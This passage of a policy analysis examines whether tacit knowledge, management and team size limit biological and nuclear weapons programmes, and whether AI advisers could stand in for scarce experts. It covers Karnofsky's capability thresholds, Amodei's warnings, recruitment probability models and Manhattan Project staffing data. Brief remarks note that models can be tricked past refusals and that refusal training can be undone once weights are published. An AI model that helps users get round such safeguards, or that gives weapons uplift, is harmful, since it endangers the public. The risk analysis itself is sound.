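Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks biological weapons depend on experience even more than nuclear ones do. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists between 2008 and 2012 and set out her theory in the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She thinks the bottleneck in making biological weapons is knowledge. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she attributes much of the confusion about these weapons to analysts applying nuclear standards to them. Analysts judge a nuclear programme by whether it can get fissile material. When they apply the same test to biology, where materials and equipment have ordinary civilian uses, they conclude that the weapons must be easy to make.

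Her main reason is that living organisms, unlike enriched uranium, are unpredictable because they respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Experience with one organism also helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches has to start learning again. She reports that leading Soviet virologists needed about five years to adapt to weapons work, even with experienced colleagues to train them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

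She also cites her colleague Kathleen Vogel's study of a virus laboratory in New York. The laboratory's work depended on a technique that universities routinely teach, but some of its members were better at it than others. A postdoctoral researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning the technique and eventually succeeded, but he could not make it work back in Belgium, perhaps because of some unmeasured difference in local conditions. One case is weak evidence, but he was a trained scientist with about a year of personal instruction, and most people working from written protocols would start with less preparation.

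Much of the knowledge in a complex project is spread across the team, so no one member has all of it, and it fades if the team breaks up. This led Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to criticise a policy she had at first supported. After the Cold War, the United States paid Soviet biologists to stay at their old institutes, often working on the same organisms as before. This did little harm where the important knowledge was held by individuals, but she argues that where it was shared, the payments kept up the skills of whole weapons teams, and that dispersing those teams would have been safer.

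Teams also need managers who get specialists to talk to one another and to admit failures. Secrecy makes both harder. The leaders of a covert programme divide the staff into separate compartments to limit what any one person could reveal, so a scientist with a problem may never learn that someone down the corridor has solved it. Leaders also promote people they trust over people who know the work. In South Africa's biological programme, a dentist with no expertise in biology ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to the programme's head. According to her book, the penalties for failure in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo were so harsh that staff faked results.

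Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer reasonably objected that the next group might happen to have an excellent manager. She answered that the need for secrecy would push even competent people to put loyalty first. That seems right for a programme with hundreds of employees, but less convincing for four or five friends who already trust each other and don't need to keep information from one another. A very small team could avoid most of the damage secrecy does, but would have fewer skills to draw on.

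Some of her evidence can be read in more than one way. When she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he first said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would need to know, and he concluded that perhaps it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. They may have forgotten how much they knew. But anyone asked to list difficulties will find some, so the second answer is not necessarily better.

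She counts only the American and Soviet programmes as successes, and limited ones. But the record is disappointing partly because it is judged by military standards, which a terrorist group would not have to meet for either biological or nuclear weapons.

### Missing skill or bad management

Slow progress is the main evidence for this whole school of thought, and it could have other causes. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, puts most of the blame on management. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a book from 2012, compared 17 national projects to build a nuclear explosive:

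| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded by 2012 | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 (Iran undecided) | about 17 years |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in success between the early and later projects. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about once in 160 times. If information and equipment had been the main obstacles, we would expect later projects to have succeeded more often, since both became easier to find. Most of the later states had also run a research reactor for years before they decided to seek a bomb.

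Hymans wrote in The Diplomat (2012) that most nuclear weapons projects up to the 1960s belonged to states whose bureaucracies encouraged scientists to work to a high professional standard. Most projects since about 1970 belonged to states with weak institutions, where political interference stifled that professionalism. Lack of money does not seem to explain the failures. Hymans said in a lecture that the developing countries that failed had outspent the developed countries that succeeded (University of Louisville, *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success*).

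The 17-year average deserves less weight than the fall in the success rate. It comes from only three countries. South Africa took about 5 years, Pakistan about 18 and North Korea about 29, so South Africa was quicker than the average early project. The figures also depend on when the count starts, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates give South Africa 8 years instead of 5. Hymans himself calls the data "hardly unimpeachable".

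The success rate is also a flawed measure because Hymans counts an abandoned project as a failure, and a government can abandon a project because an ally objects, however good its engineers are. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect in 1970, the year where the table divides. Hymans thinks such factors matter but cannot account for the whole pattern. In a discussion of his book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*), Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that meddling leaders had caused the failures.

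The causes of Iraq's failure to build a nuclear weapon are hard to separate. Its programme had ample money, a fairly large technical workforce and plenty of computing power, and it bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but after about fifteen years it still had no weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that its weak point was a "lack of skilled personnel". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the regime replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, which would make the shortage of skill a result of bad management. An Israeli air raid in 1981, which neither skill nor good management could have prevented, also made a key reactor useless and forced the programme to change course.

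These explanations partly overlap, because an organisation accumulates tacit knowledge when experienced people stay, teach others and talk openly about mistakes, and whether they do so depends largely on how their superiors treat them. The distinction still matters for judging what outside help could achieve. A visiting expert could relieve a shortage of skill but could do much less for a programme whose director punishes bad news.

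### Tools, kits and instructions

Dennis's example of the DNA-copying machine suggests that better tools might reduce the need for experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws a different lesson from the same machine. One of her former students found that it automates only temperature control, and that people still have to work out what went wrong when it fails. She makes a similar point about ready-made laboratory kits. Scientists fill online forums with questions about them, and a solution that worked for one laboratory often doesn't work for another.

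She is probably right that such tools still need a user with some experience, but a tool can still greatly increase the number of people able to do a task. The forums are also evidence both for and against her view, since every useful answer is know-how that somebody has put into words.

Large purchases have been less effective. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that inspectors found enrichment equipment in Libya and Iraq still in its delivery crates, because nobody there knew how to use it. Dennis is similarly sceptical about the complete bomb-making system that a Pakistani-led smuggling network promised to Libya. The Libyans would have depended on the supplier for every skill needed to run it. These examples show that equipment is of little use to a country with almost no relevant expertise, but they are weaker evidence about a country or group that lacks only one or two skills.

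Some knowledge that seems tacit has merely not been written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of sapphire, a material that physicists use in lasers. Soviet scientists reported measurements of its quality that were so much better than Western ones that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. Physicists hang the sapphire from a greased thread to take the measurement, and the Soviet group had been greasing the thread with oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. A published paper could have included that detail in one sentence. But even after watching an expert, the British scientists needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

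Instructional video falls somewhere between a manual and a teacher. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people learn some laboratory skills by watching and imitating a colleague, and that scientists persist longer with a difficult method once they have seen it work. A good video could help with both, but it can't correct the viewer, whereas a colleague at the same bench might notice a mistake that the learner doesn't know he is making. There is little historical evidence on how far video can replace a teacher, and experiments are a better way to find out.

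MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves warn against projecting the experience of the 1940s onto the present, because techniques become standardised over time. The same warning applies to their interviews, since their article is now more than thirty years old.

### What would count against the view

Supporters of this view can easily make it fit any evidence, by saying that a failed programme lacked tacit knowledge and that a slow but successful one was still acquiring it. The view is testable only if they can name a result that would count against it. In biology, researchers can look for such a result with harmless tasks. If novices with good instructions did as well as people with years of laboratory experience, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case would be much weaker.

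Some evidence from nuclear weapons programmes contradicts this view. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without extensive personal contact with earlier designers. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, the first test in every overseas programme seemed to have worked, and they conceded that this counts against a strong version of their argument. North Korea's first test, in 2006, failed. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. These facts rule out the claim that a new team must learn from veterans, but they are compatible with Dennis's more modest claim that inexperience makes a programme slower and more expensive.

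Nobody has been able to measure properly how much inexperience slows weapon design, because almost every programme had to produce its fissile material while it was designing the weapon. Livermore is an exception, since it could draw on the American stockpile from the start. Its first successful test came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened, but it was not trying to copy an existing weapon.

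A fairer test would be a team that had both a proven design and the material to build it. Pakistan may have come close in 1982, when, according to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave it blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks the gift made little difference to Pakistan's pace, as we would expect if this view is right. But the reports rely on the word of a controversial scientist, and Pakistan had already been working on a bomb for about ten years, so its staff were no longer beginners.

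## The view that AI could supply the missing experts

Both older views assume that a project short of experts has to recruit or train them. Some researchers and AI developers now argue that an AI system could do much of those experts' work, so a weapon would need as much expertise as before but fewer people to provide it.

### How the argument works

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, starts from the claim that someone with the right training and experience could plausibly produce certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget. Such a person might also be able to guide a relative novice remotely, by answering questions and looking at photographs and video of the work. An AI system that advised as well as that person could do the same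 for every user at once.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that an AI able to do an expert's work could also guide someone else through it, and Karnofsky says only that this might be true. His earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, on if-then commitments, describes a way to check the assumption without using AI. Researchers would set two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks and let one group chat online with a human specialist. If the advised group did no better, an AI system with the same knowledge would probably not help much either. The test could still underestimate how much an AI would help, because an AI adviser is available at any hour and can cover several fields, unlike most human specialists.

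Amodei compares the help AI could give to technical support that guides a non-technical person through one problem after another, but over weeks or months. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who predicted about 25 years earlier that new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". The catastrophe Joy feared has not happened, which Amodei attributes to expertise in biological weapons staying scarce even as the materials became easier to get. He worries that AI could end that scarcity.

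Specialists train for years, which gives supervisors and colleagues time to get to know them, and some employers run background checks. A specialist whom a group approaches can also refuse to help or go to the police. These checks are probably one reason why skilled people so rarely misuse what they know, although the checks sometimes fail. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. An AI system without safeguards would provide the same skill without any of these checks, and developers who train their models to refuse dangerous requests are trying to restore something like them.

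Brent and McKelvey wrote their RAND paper largely to rebut the objection that advice is useless to people without practical skill. They ask how much of what is called tacit knowledge is really hard to put into words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, they divide practical skill into separate abilities, such as adapting a choice to local conditions or working out why something failed, and argue that an AI model might be able to give guidance on each.

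Brent and McKelvey draw part of their evidence from Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist, who had no real scientific training but learned enough difficult chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. His notes record repeated setbacks and how he got past them. The rest of the evidence comes from dialogues with three AI models from 2024. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' guidance on a virology task to be accurate, and they conclude that models of that generation could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

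Breivik's case shows that a determined person can gain some practical skill without a teacher. But it is a single case, picked because he succeeded, and it comes from chemistry. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who thinks experience with one organism helps little with another, would be unlikely to accept his case as a guide to biology. The dialogues tested whether the models gave correct advice, not whether a novice could follow it.

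Two of the people making the argument have a stake in AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Karnofsky discloses that he is married to its president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Warnings like these could help a company by making its product sound powerful, but they also invite regulation, so it is hard to say whether a stake would lead someone to overstate the risk or understate it. Fortune (2026) points out that Amodei has been giving such warnings for years.

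### Three kinds of user

How much an AI adviser adds depends on which skills the user already has. A lone novice lacks nearly every skill the work requires. A small group may have only some of the specialties. A modest state programme probably has staff in most of the relevant fields, but few of them are among the best in the world.

Karnofsky illustrates his capability threshold for the novice with figures of $50,000, six months and a one-in-ten chance of success. A fair test would compare novices who use AI with similar people who have search engines and textbooks but no AI, since some of them might succeed without it.

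Karnofsky sets a higher threshold for states. An AI system would cross it if it enabled several moderately resourced programmes to do at least as well as a well-funded team of top experts could have done in 2023. Fixing the year keeps the standard from rising as top experts start to use AI. He thinks a secret programme might find it easier and less risky to work with AI than to recruit leading scientists. He gives a similar threshold for state cyber operations. The safeguards would also have to be stronger than those against novices, because a government might steal the model itself.

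He suggests testing for the state threshold by giving AI to people as skilled as those second-tier programmes employ, and setting them safe tasks that ordinarily require top-tier expertise. He cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. That experiment also shows that such tests can be hard to interpret, since people still disagree six decades later about what the three physicists' paper design proved.

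Both thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky calls them a sketch that further analysis may undermine. He sets no threshold for the small group, although it may have the most to gain. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists on all three kinds of weapon. They report that, for biological weapons, AI gives the most help to state programmes designing new agents and to "mid-level" users, who are scientists without weapons-specific knowledge.

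That finding fits the estimates of the smallest nuclear team, which depended partly on how many fields one person could cover. With a good adviser, an ordinary specialist might cover more fields. A group like this also has someone who is already used to working in a laboratory or workshop and can act on the advice.

### What a smaller team would change

A simple model with invented numbers shows why replacing specialists could matter so much. Suppose a secret project has a 50% chance of recruiting each specialist it needs without anyone finding out. If the attempts are independent, each additional specialist halves the chance of recruiting them all. Suppose the project also needs something AI cannot supply, such as fissile material, and has a 1% chance of getting it.

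| Specialists still to recruit | Chance of recruiting them all | Chance of also getting the material |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.125% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 1% |

An AI system that did the work of seven of the ten specialists would raise the chance of a full team from about one in a thousand to one in eight, a 128-fold increase. Replacing two of the remaining three would only quadruple the chance, to one in two, but would add far more percentage points.

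The need for material limits the project's chance of success to 1%, however many specialists AI replaces, and if the material is out of reach, the project cannot succeed at all. The 128-fold increase is the same in both columns, so AI can multiply a group's chances many times over and still leave it very unlikely to succeed. A state that already has the material would get the full benefit.

The result also depends on how hard recruitment is. If a project has a 90% chance of recruiting each specialist, it recruits all ten about 35% of the time. If AI replaces seven of them, it recruits the other three about 73% of the time, which only roughly doubles its chances. Most states are probably in that position or a better one. AI would help them more by improving the quality of the work than by filling empty posts.

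Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, as it was for the 20 steps of a terrorist nuclear attack. Specialists know one another, so the first recruit may bring in two colleagues, and some groups are better at recruiting than others. If half of all groups succeed with each specialist 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but about 17% of groups recruit all ten specialists and 37% recruit all three. AI again roughly doubles the chance of a full team instead of multiplying it by 128.

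The risk of exposure, however, favors small teams. One recruit who talks can give away everyone who joined earlier, and the danger lasts as long as the project does. Even if a team of ten and a team of three both get through recruitment safely, the larger team has more people who might talk in its second year. The model leaves this risk out, so it probably understates the advantage of a small team.

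It also treats AI as a perfect replacement. If the system did each of the seven jobs adequately 80% of the time, again independently, the chance of a complete and competent team would fall from 12.5% to 2.6%. That is still about 27 times the chance of recruiting all ten. But a group with no specialist in a field has nobody to notice when the system's advice is wrong, and one system's mistakes in seven fields may have a common cause.

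Nobody knows the real values of these probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Dark Speculation* with Karnofsky's scenario of an AI-assisted biological weapon. Analysts can estimate how often a new drug will damage the liver because doctors know what liver damage looks like and have many cases to count. They have no such cases of AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI may also cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance specialists estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The method would still rest on judgement, but it might restrain both complacency and overreaction.

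### Weak actors and strong ones

Researchers had built models of this kind before AI advisers became a concern. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treated a harmful biological release as a chain of independent steps. In their model, powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but weak actors far outnumber them.

Whether many weak groups or a few strong ones are the greater danger depends largely on the number of steps in the chain. To take invented numbers again, imagine 1,000 weak groups that each pass a step 30% of the time, and one strong group that passes 95% of the time. With ten steps, the strong group can expect about 100 times as many successes as all the weak groups together. With six steps the two sides are about level, and with two the weak groups can expect about 100 times as many successes as the strong one. An AI system that removed some of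 the steps, or made them much easier, would therefore shift the risk towards people who are now too weak to matter. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. Removing easier steps therefore helps them much less.

Montague (2023) replied that governments should concentrate on intelligence gathering, because a programme able to create a highly dangerous agent would leave a large footprint. In Montague's summary, Sandberg and Nelson believed that amateurs and disgruntled students together posed most of the danger. Their model gives that result only when the chain of steps is short, and for longer chains the likeliest culprit is a powerful actor, which is also Montague's view. The disagreement is therefore about how many difficult steps remain, which a model cannot determine.

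### AI and nuclear proliferation

The most detailed attempt to quantify AI's effect on efforts to build nuclear weapons is about states. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) think language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. (David Allison, a political scientist at Yale, is not the Graham Allison who warned of nuclear terrorism.) They simulated a race between technologies for concealing a state's weapons programme and technologies for detecting it.

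In the race between detection and concealment, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20. Detection rises by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have tended to improve monitoring in bursts after a crisis. Concealment rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, quickly at first and then more slowly. The gap between the scores sets the chance that others discover a secret programme, which is about 50% when the scores are equal and never falls below 10%. Allison and Herzog give each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance per year of starting such a programme, which produces a rate of one every 20 years.

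They tried three growth rates for concealment. The fastest matches the rate at which some AI abilities were improving in 2025. They also tested a large early investment in detection, with three jumps of 10 to 12 points. In another variant, states become up to four times as likely to start a programme once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

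| Concealment doubles every | Usual detection | Large investment in detection | Usual detection, more attempts | Large investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The investment nearly eliminates the risk if concealment improves slowly, but does little if concealment improves fast. By the simulation's formulas, concealment in the fastest case overtakes detection after about 13 months without the investment and about 17 with it. Allison and Herzog conclude that if progress is that fast, governments would gain more by controlling the enabling technologies or giving states less reason to want a bomb.

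These figures follow closely from the assumptions of one attempt every 20 years and at most a 90% chance of escaping notice. Those assumptions cap the expected number of undetected programmes in a decade at 0.45, and the fastest case gives 0.40. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. This looks like a mistake, because their formula gives a reduction of about 6%.

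More importantly for the argument about experts, the simulation has no separate term for skilled staff. It assumes that concealment improves as fast as AI does, and it counts an undetected programme as a success whether or not its engineers could finish a weapon. The ceiling of 120 stands for limits on material, but it is about twice the level that detection normally reaches, so a shortage of material never stops a programme. Allison and Herzog describe the index behind the simulation as a way to structure analysis, not a prediction. The simulation shows how quickly the risk could grow if AI helped states hide their programmes, but not whether AI does help them.

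Bajema and Zarka reached a less alarming conclusion by surveying experts in a year-long study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Between 17 and 53 people answered most of the core questions, depending on the weapon. In the survey's summary, AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", because it does most for people who already have expertise and resources. For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help with simulation and some manufacturing, and to offer more to a state new to the field than to an established power with refined designs. But AI cannot produce fissile material or replace experience of assembling and maintaining complex systems, and they do not think it significantly reduces the overall cost or risk of a programme.

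The experts were judging the models of 2024 and 2025. One of the study's reasons for doubt was that public models often give plausible but wrong answers in specialised fields. That reason has weakened somewhat as models have improved. The point about fissile material is unaffected, because nearly all the people who make it are supporting workers, whom an AI adviser cannot replace. Bajema and Zarka accept that this could change if AI gains capable robots or matches human knowledge in every field. They also list smaller teams among the economic trends behind chemical and biological weapons.

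Allison and Herzog discuss another doubt, which they attribute to a 2025 paper by Montgomery, that states with weak institutions have struggled to absorb complicated nuclear technology and may struggle with AI as well. Allison and Herzog answer that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who use it well, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. This is a good reply to the claim that states will lack skilled users, but it does not answer Hymans's point about bad management.

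### Advice is not hands

The most common objection to this argument is that an AI adviser cannot do the physical work. Experts told Bajema and Zarka that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka add that automated equipment often creates a need for new practical skills instead of eliminating the old ones.

Brent and McKelvey would reply that much of what people call practical skill consists of decisions, which an adviser can help with. The British scientists needed both a missing detail and a year of practice to make the sapphire measurements, so both sides seem partly right. An AI adviser that can look at photographs or video may shorten such practice because, unlike a recorded lesson, it can correct the learner, though it can't feel what the learner's hands are doing.

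The objection is weaker for a small group that already has practical experience. A trained chemist who lacks knowledge of a neighbouring field is missing much less than a novice, and a larger share of that missing knowledge is probably in books and papers.

Amodei complains that sceptics have changed their objections as models improved. In 2023 they said AI offered nothing an internet search could not find. Later they said it could not help make a weapon from beginning to end. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought the models were close to the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process.

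This history is a good reason to distrust any objection based on what models could not do in a particular year. It is less relevant to practical skill, because a model's answers can improve a great deal while the user's manual skill stays the same.

### Traces and defences

A person who uses a company's AI system sends every question to the company, whereas a human adviser can keep the questions secret. Amodei describes a second layer of protection at Anthropic, a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons even when someone has tricked the main model into giving them. For some models, this program accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Not every company has one, and he worries that competition will tempt some to go without it to save money.

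These protections fail if the user controls the model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, may be able to undo its training to refuse, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves could steal others. The user can then run the model privately, without any company seeing the questions. How much protection the traces offer therefore depends on how far the best published models fall short of being useful advisers.

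A smaller team would also leave fewer of the signs that Montague wants intelligence agencies to look for, because it would recruit and pay fewer people. But agencies could still look for its purchases and premises, which for a nuclear programme would include the plants that make the fissile material.

Defenders can use AI too, and they have other means of protection. Karnofsky accepts that tight enough controls on key materials and technologies might keep the risk low even if AI became a first-rate adviser. Such controls would be a bottleneck like those in the recruitment model. Amodei supports stronger controls but does not think they can replace safeguards on AI. He is pessimistic about defence after a biological attack, because a disease spreads by itself while treatment and vaccination have to reach large numbers of people quickly. But he thinks defenders might keep up with cyberattacks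 if they invest enough.

### How many people would try

The last objection is that hardly anyone wants to cause mass death. Bajema and Zarka argue that much writing on AI and biological weapons covers only what people could do, not what they intend. The relevant information has become more accessible over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have gone from interest to action. Conventional weapons are easier to get and to control, so a group that wants to kill has little reason to pursue biological ones.

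Amodei concedes much of this. He notes that a biological attack might well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible. But he replies that one case would be enough, and that ideological terrorists, such as the September 2001 hijackers, have shown far more patience than the typical disturbed loner.

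The record of the past three decades is evidence that few people have the motive, but during that time almost nobody without training could expect to succeed. Some people may never have considered such an attack because it was plainly beyond them. Allison and Herzog allow for a similar effect among states in the variant where attempts increase as concealment gets easier. In their fastest case, with the usual detection, the additional attempts raise the expected number of undetected programmes in a decade from 0.40 to 1.44. They limited the increase in attempts to fourfold because that seemed plausible, and had no precedent from which to derive the limit.

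## How many people nuclear programmes have employed

Most people who have worked on nuclear weapons programmes built or ran plants, and few designed weapons. The evidence comes mainly from the United States, where the Manhattan Project left detailed employment records, and South Africa, where officials described the country's small secret arsenal after it was dismantled.

The table compares these two programmes with four others. A dash marks a missing figure, which doesn't mean that nobody has one.

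| Programme | Years | Core team | Supporting workforce | Cost | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 | Some fraction of an estimated 6,000–10,000 scientists | About 125,000 at the peak and 485,000 hires by August 1945, both including scientists | $1.8 billion (about $30 billion in 2016 prices) | British research, British and refugee scientists | Three bombs by August 1945 |
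| Soviet Union | 1943–49 | About 20 scientists in 1943, later size — | About 600,000 in all (source unclear) | — | Espionage, captured German uranium | First test in 1949 |
| South Africa | 1971–89 | 3 engineers on early studies, about 20 people building devices in the early 1980s | Weapons staff of about 100, later 300; enrichment plant — | Weapons work only: about $3 million a year, later $6–7 million | Training abroad, an American research reactor, imported equipment | Six devices and parts of a seventh |
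| India | Up to 1974 | — | — | — | Canadian research reactor | First test in 1974 |
| Pakistan | 1970s–1998 | — | — | — | Stolen European technology, Chinese bomb design | First tests in 1998 |
| Iraq | About 15 years, to 1991 | — | "Fairly large", number — | Billions of dollars | Equipment from Western companies | No weapon |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The American totals include everyone from bricklayers to Nobel laureates, while the South African figures leave out staff at the plant that enriched the uranium. For India, Pakistan and Iraq, readers can use the table to compare only help and results.

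### Half a million hires

The Manhattan Project's peak employment of about 125,000, in June 1944, counts only contractors' staff. It omits several thousand military personnel, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Wellerstein's short history, *The Manhattan Project*, adds that the subcontractors who supplied raw materials probably involved even more people.

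Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project had made about 485,000 hires by August 1945, when the atomic bombs fell on Japan. Ord estimates that the work took around 220,000 person-years. If both figures are about right, the average hire stayed for less than six months.

Turnover was highest among construction workers. At Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium, about 20% of them left in an average month. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, the monthly average was 17% for construction workers and 6.6% for operating staff. Even at the lower rate, departures over a year equalled nearly 80% of the operating staff. A project can keep running with such high turnover only if new workers learn their jobs quickly.

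Wellerstein writes that practically none of Oak Ridge's thousands of employees knew what they were producing. At one plant, operators sat on stools, watched indicators and turned dials when the readings changed. Specialists had turned their judgement into a procedure that other people could follow without understanding it. This somewhat resembles Karnofsky's idea of an expert guiding novices, but the Oak Ridge novices used machines that specialists had designed, built and adjusted for them, and presumably had supervisors nearby.

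Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for roughly 80% of the Manhattan Project's labour and spending. Construction took about two-thirds of both the person-years and the money, by Ord's figures. Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the cost, and research and development elsewhere for another 4%.

The scientists mattered more than these shares suggest. Ord points out that they were cheap to employ but scarce, partly because radar and other wartime projects needed them too. The United States could find tens of thousands more builders within a year, but no country could have gained many more elite scientists before the war ended, however much it paid. An AI system able to do these scientists' work would have relieved that shortage.

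### How many of them were scientists

The Manhattan Project never carefully counted its scientists. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, which preserves the project's history, told Ord that between 6,000 and 10,000 took part across the country, with roughly a third to a half of them, or 2,000 to 5,000, at Los Alamos. The upper end is hard to believe, because Wellerstein reports that Los Alamos ended the war with just over 2,500 people in all jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi give a slightly higher figure of about 3,000 technical staff, and people who left early would add more, but neither brings the total near 5,000 scientists.

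If the national estimate is right, scientists made up 1% to 2% of all hires. They did a larger share of the work, because they probably stayed longer than the builders. If each worked for two years, they contributed 12,000 to 20,000 of the 220,000 person-years, or 5% to 9%. The core team was smaller than this group, since many of the scientists were juniors whom the project could have replaced, but the employment records don't show how much smaller.

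The scientists were also more varied than their reputation suggests. Wellerstein finds roughly equal numbers of physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers at Los Alamos, and the celebrated theoretical physicists were far fewer than the engineers or the experimental physicists. Physicists promoted a version of the story that centred on themselves, and the government found the physics easier to declassify than the other work. That may be one reason people who ask how few experts a bomb requires, including the managers of the Livermore experiment, have tended to ask about physicists.

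All these figures come from a project carried out in a great hurry, whose three years of major work are still the shortest of any nuclear weapons programme. Nobody knew in advance which method of making the fissile material would succeed, so the managers built plants for several at once and developed two kinds of bomb in parallel. They had little reason to economise, because by Ord's calculation the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. A later project that chose one method from the start would need far fewer people.

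The Soviet programme started even smaller, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, according to Ord. It may eventually have employed about 600,000 people, but Wellerstein mentions that number only as an estimate he had seen, without a source. If that is roughly right, the Soviet Union used a similar share of its population to the United States, despite having thousands of pages of stolen reports. We would expect this if documents save a programme some research but hardly any construction. But Soviet leaders were also in a hurry, so their workforce is no better guide to the minimum needed than the American one.

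### Which steps were hard, and for whom

The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had nuclear programmes during the Second World War, which gives Ord a rough natural experiment. Ord divides the making of the first bomb into requirements and grades the difficulty of each by how long it took to meet, how many of the five programmes failed at it, and the details of the case.

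Almost every major power could complete an easy step in less than a year. Some of them failed at medium steps or lost years on them. A hard step took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. The most extreme steps took either many years of worldwide scientific work or the largest industrial project undertaken until then.

Ord also separates "insight", where very talented people can make sudden progress, from "grind", where progress comes steadily from money and less skilled labour. The discovery of fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, was mostly insight. Physicists had been causing fission since 1934, but scientists took four years to understand what was happening. Within about a week of the news coming out in January 1939, three physicists independently saw that fission might set off a chain reaction. Both ideas are now in school textbooks, so a new programme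 doesn't need to rediscover them.

Producing the fissile material was mostly tedious work. Enrichment alone took about 60% of the budget, and it looked so laborious that many scientists at first doubted whether a bomb was worth pursuing.

Good teams also spent years making technical mistakes that people elsewhere had already avoided. British and German scientists made the same incorrect measurement of one material and gave up on it. The Americans later told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered it. The American programme missed a basic problem with its approach for two years, until British colleagues explained the problem and the solution. Soviet scientists had concluded that an important line of work was out of reach, but they found their error almost immediately after spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were pursuing it.

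These cases support the argument that an expert adviser can be very valuable, since a single conversation could have saved each team a great deal of time. But none of the teams knew it had made a mistake, so an adviser would have had to review the work and offer the correction without being asked. Historians and scientists have since published these corrections, so a group today would gain from an adviser only where it made new mistakes.

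Some steps depended on exceptional people. Ord thinks one of the two wartime designs probably could not have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. A project without a wartime deadline might have managed with less gifted people and more years.

The project also depended on people whose contribution was not scientific. For three years an ineffective committee ran the American work and spent only about $15 million. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away an important British report without showing it to the committee's scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade the physicist Ernest Lawrence and others to press for a full effort. Over the next three years the programme spent more than a hundred times as much. Wellerstein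 considers it plausible that General Groves was the most indispensable person in this larger project. Estimates of the smallest team usually count designers and technicians, but a manager like Groves also belongs in the core team, at least for a large project.

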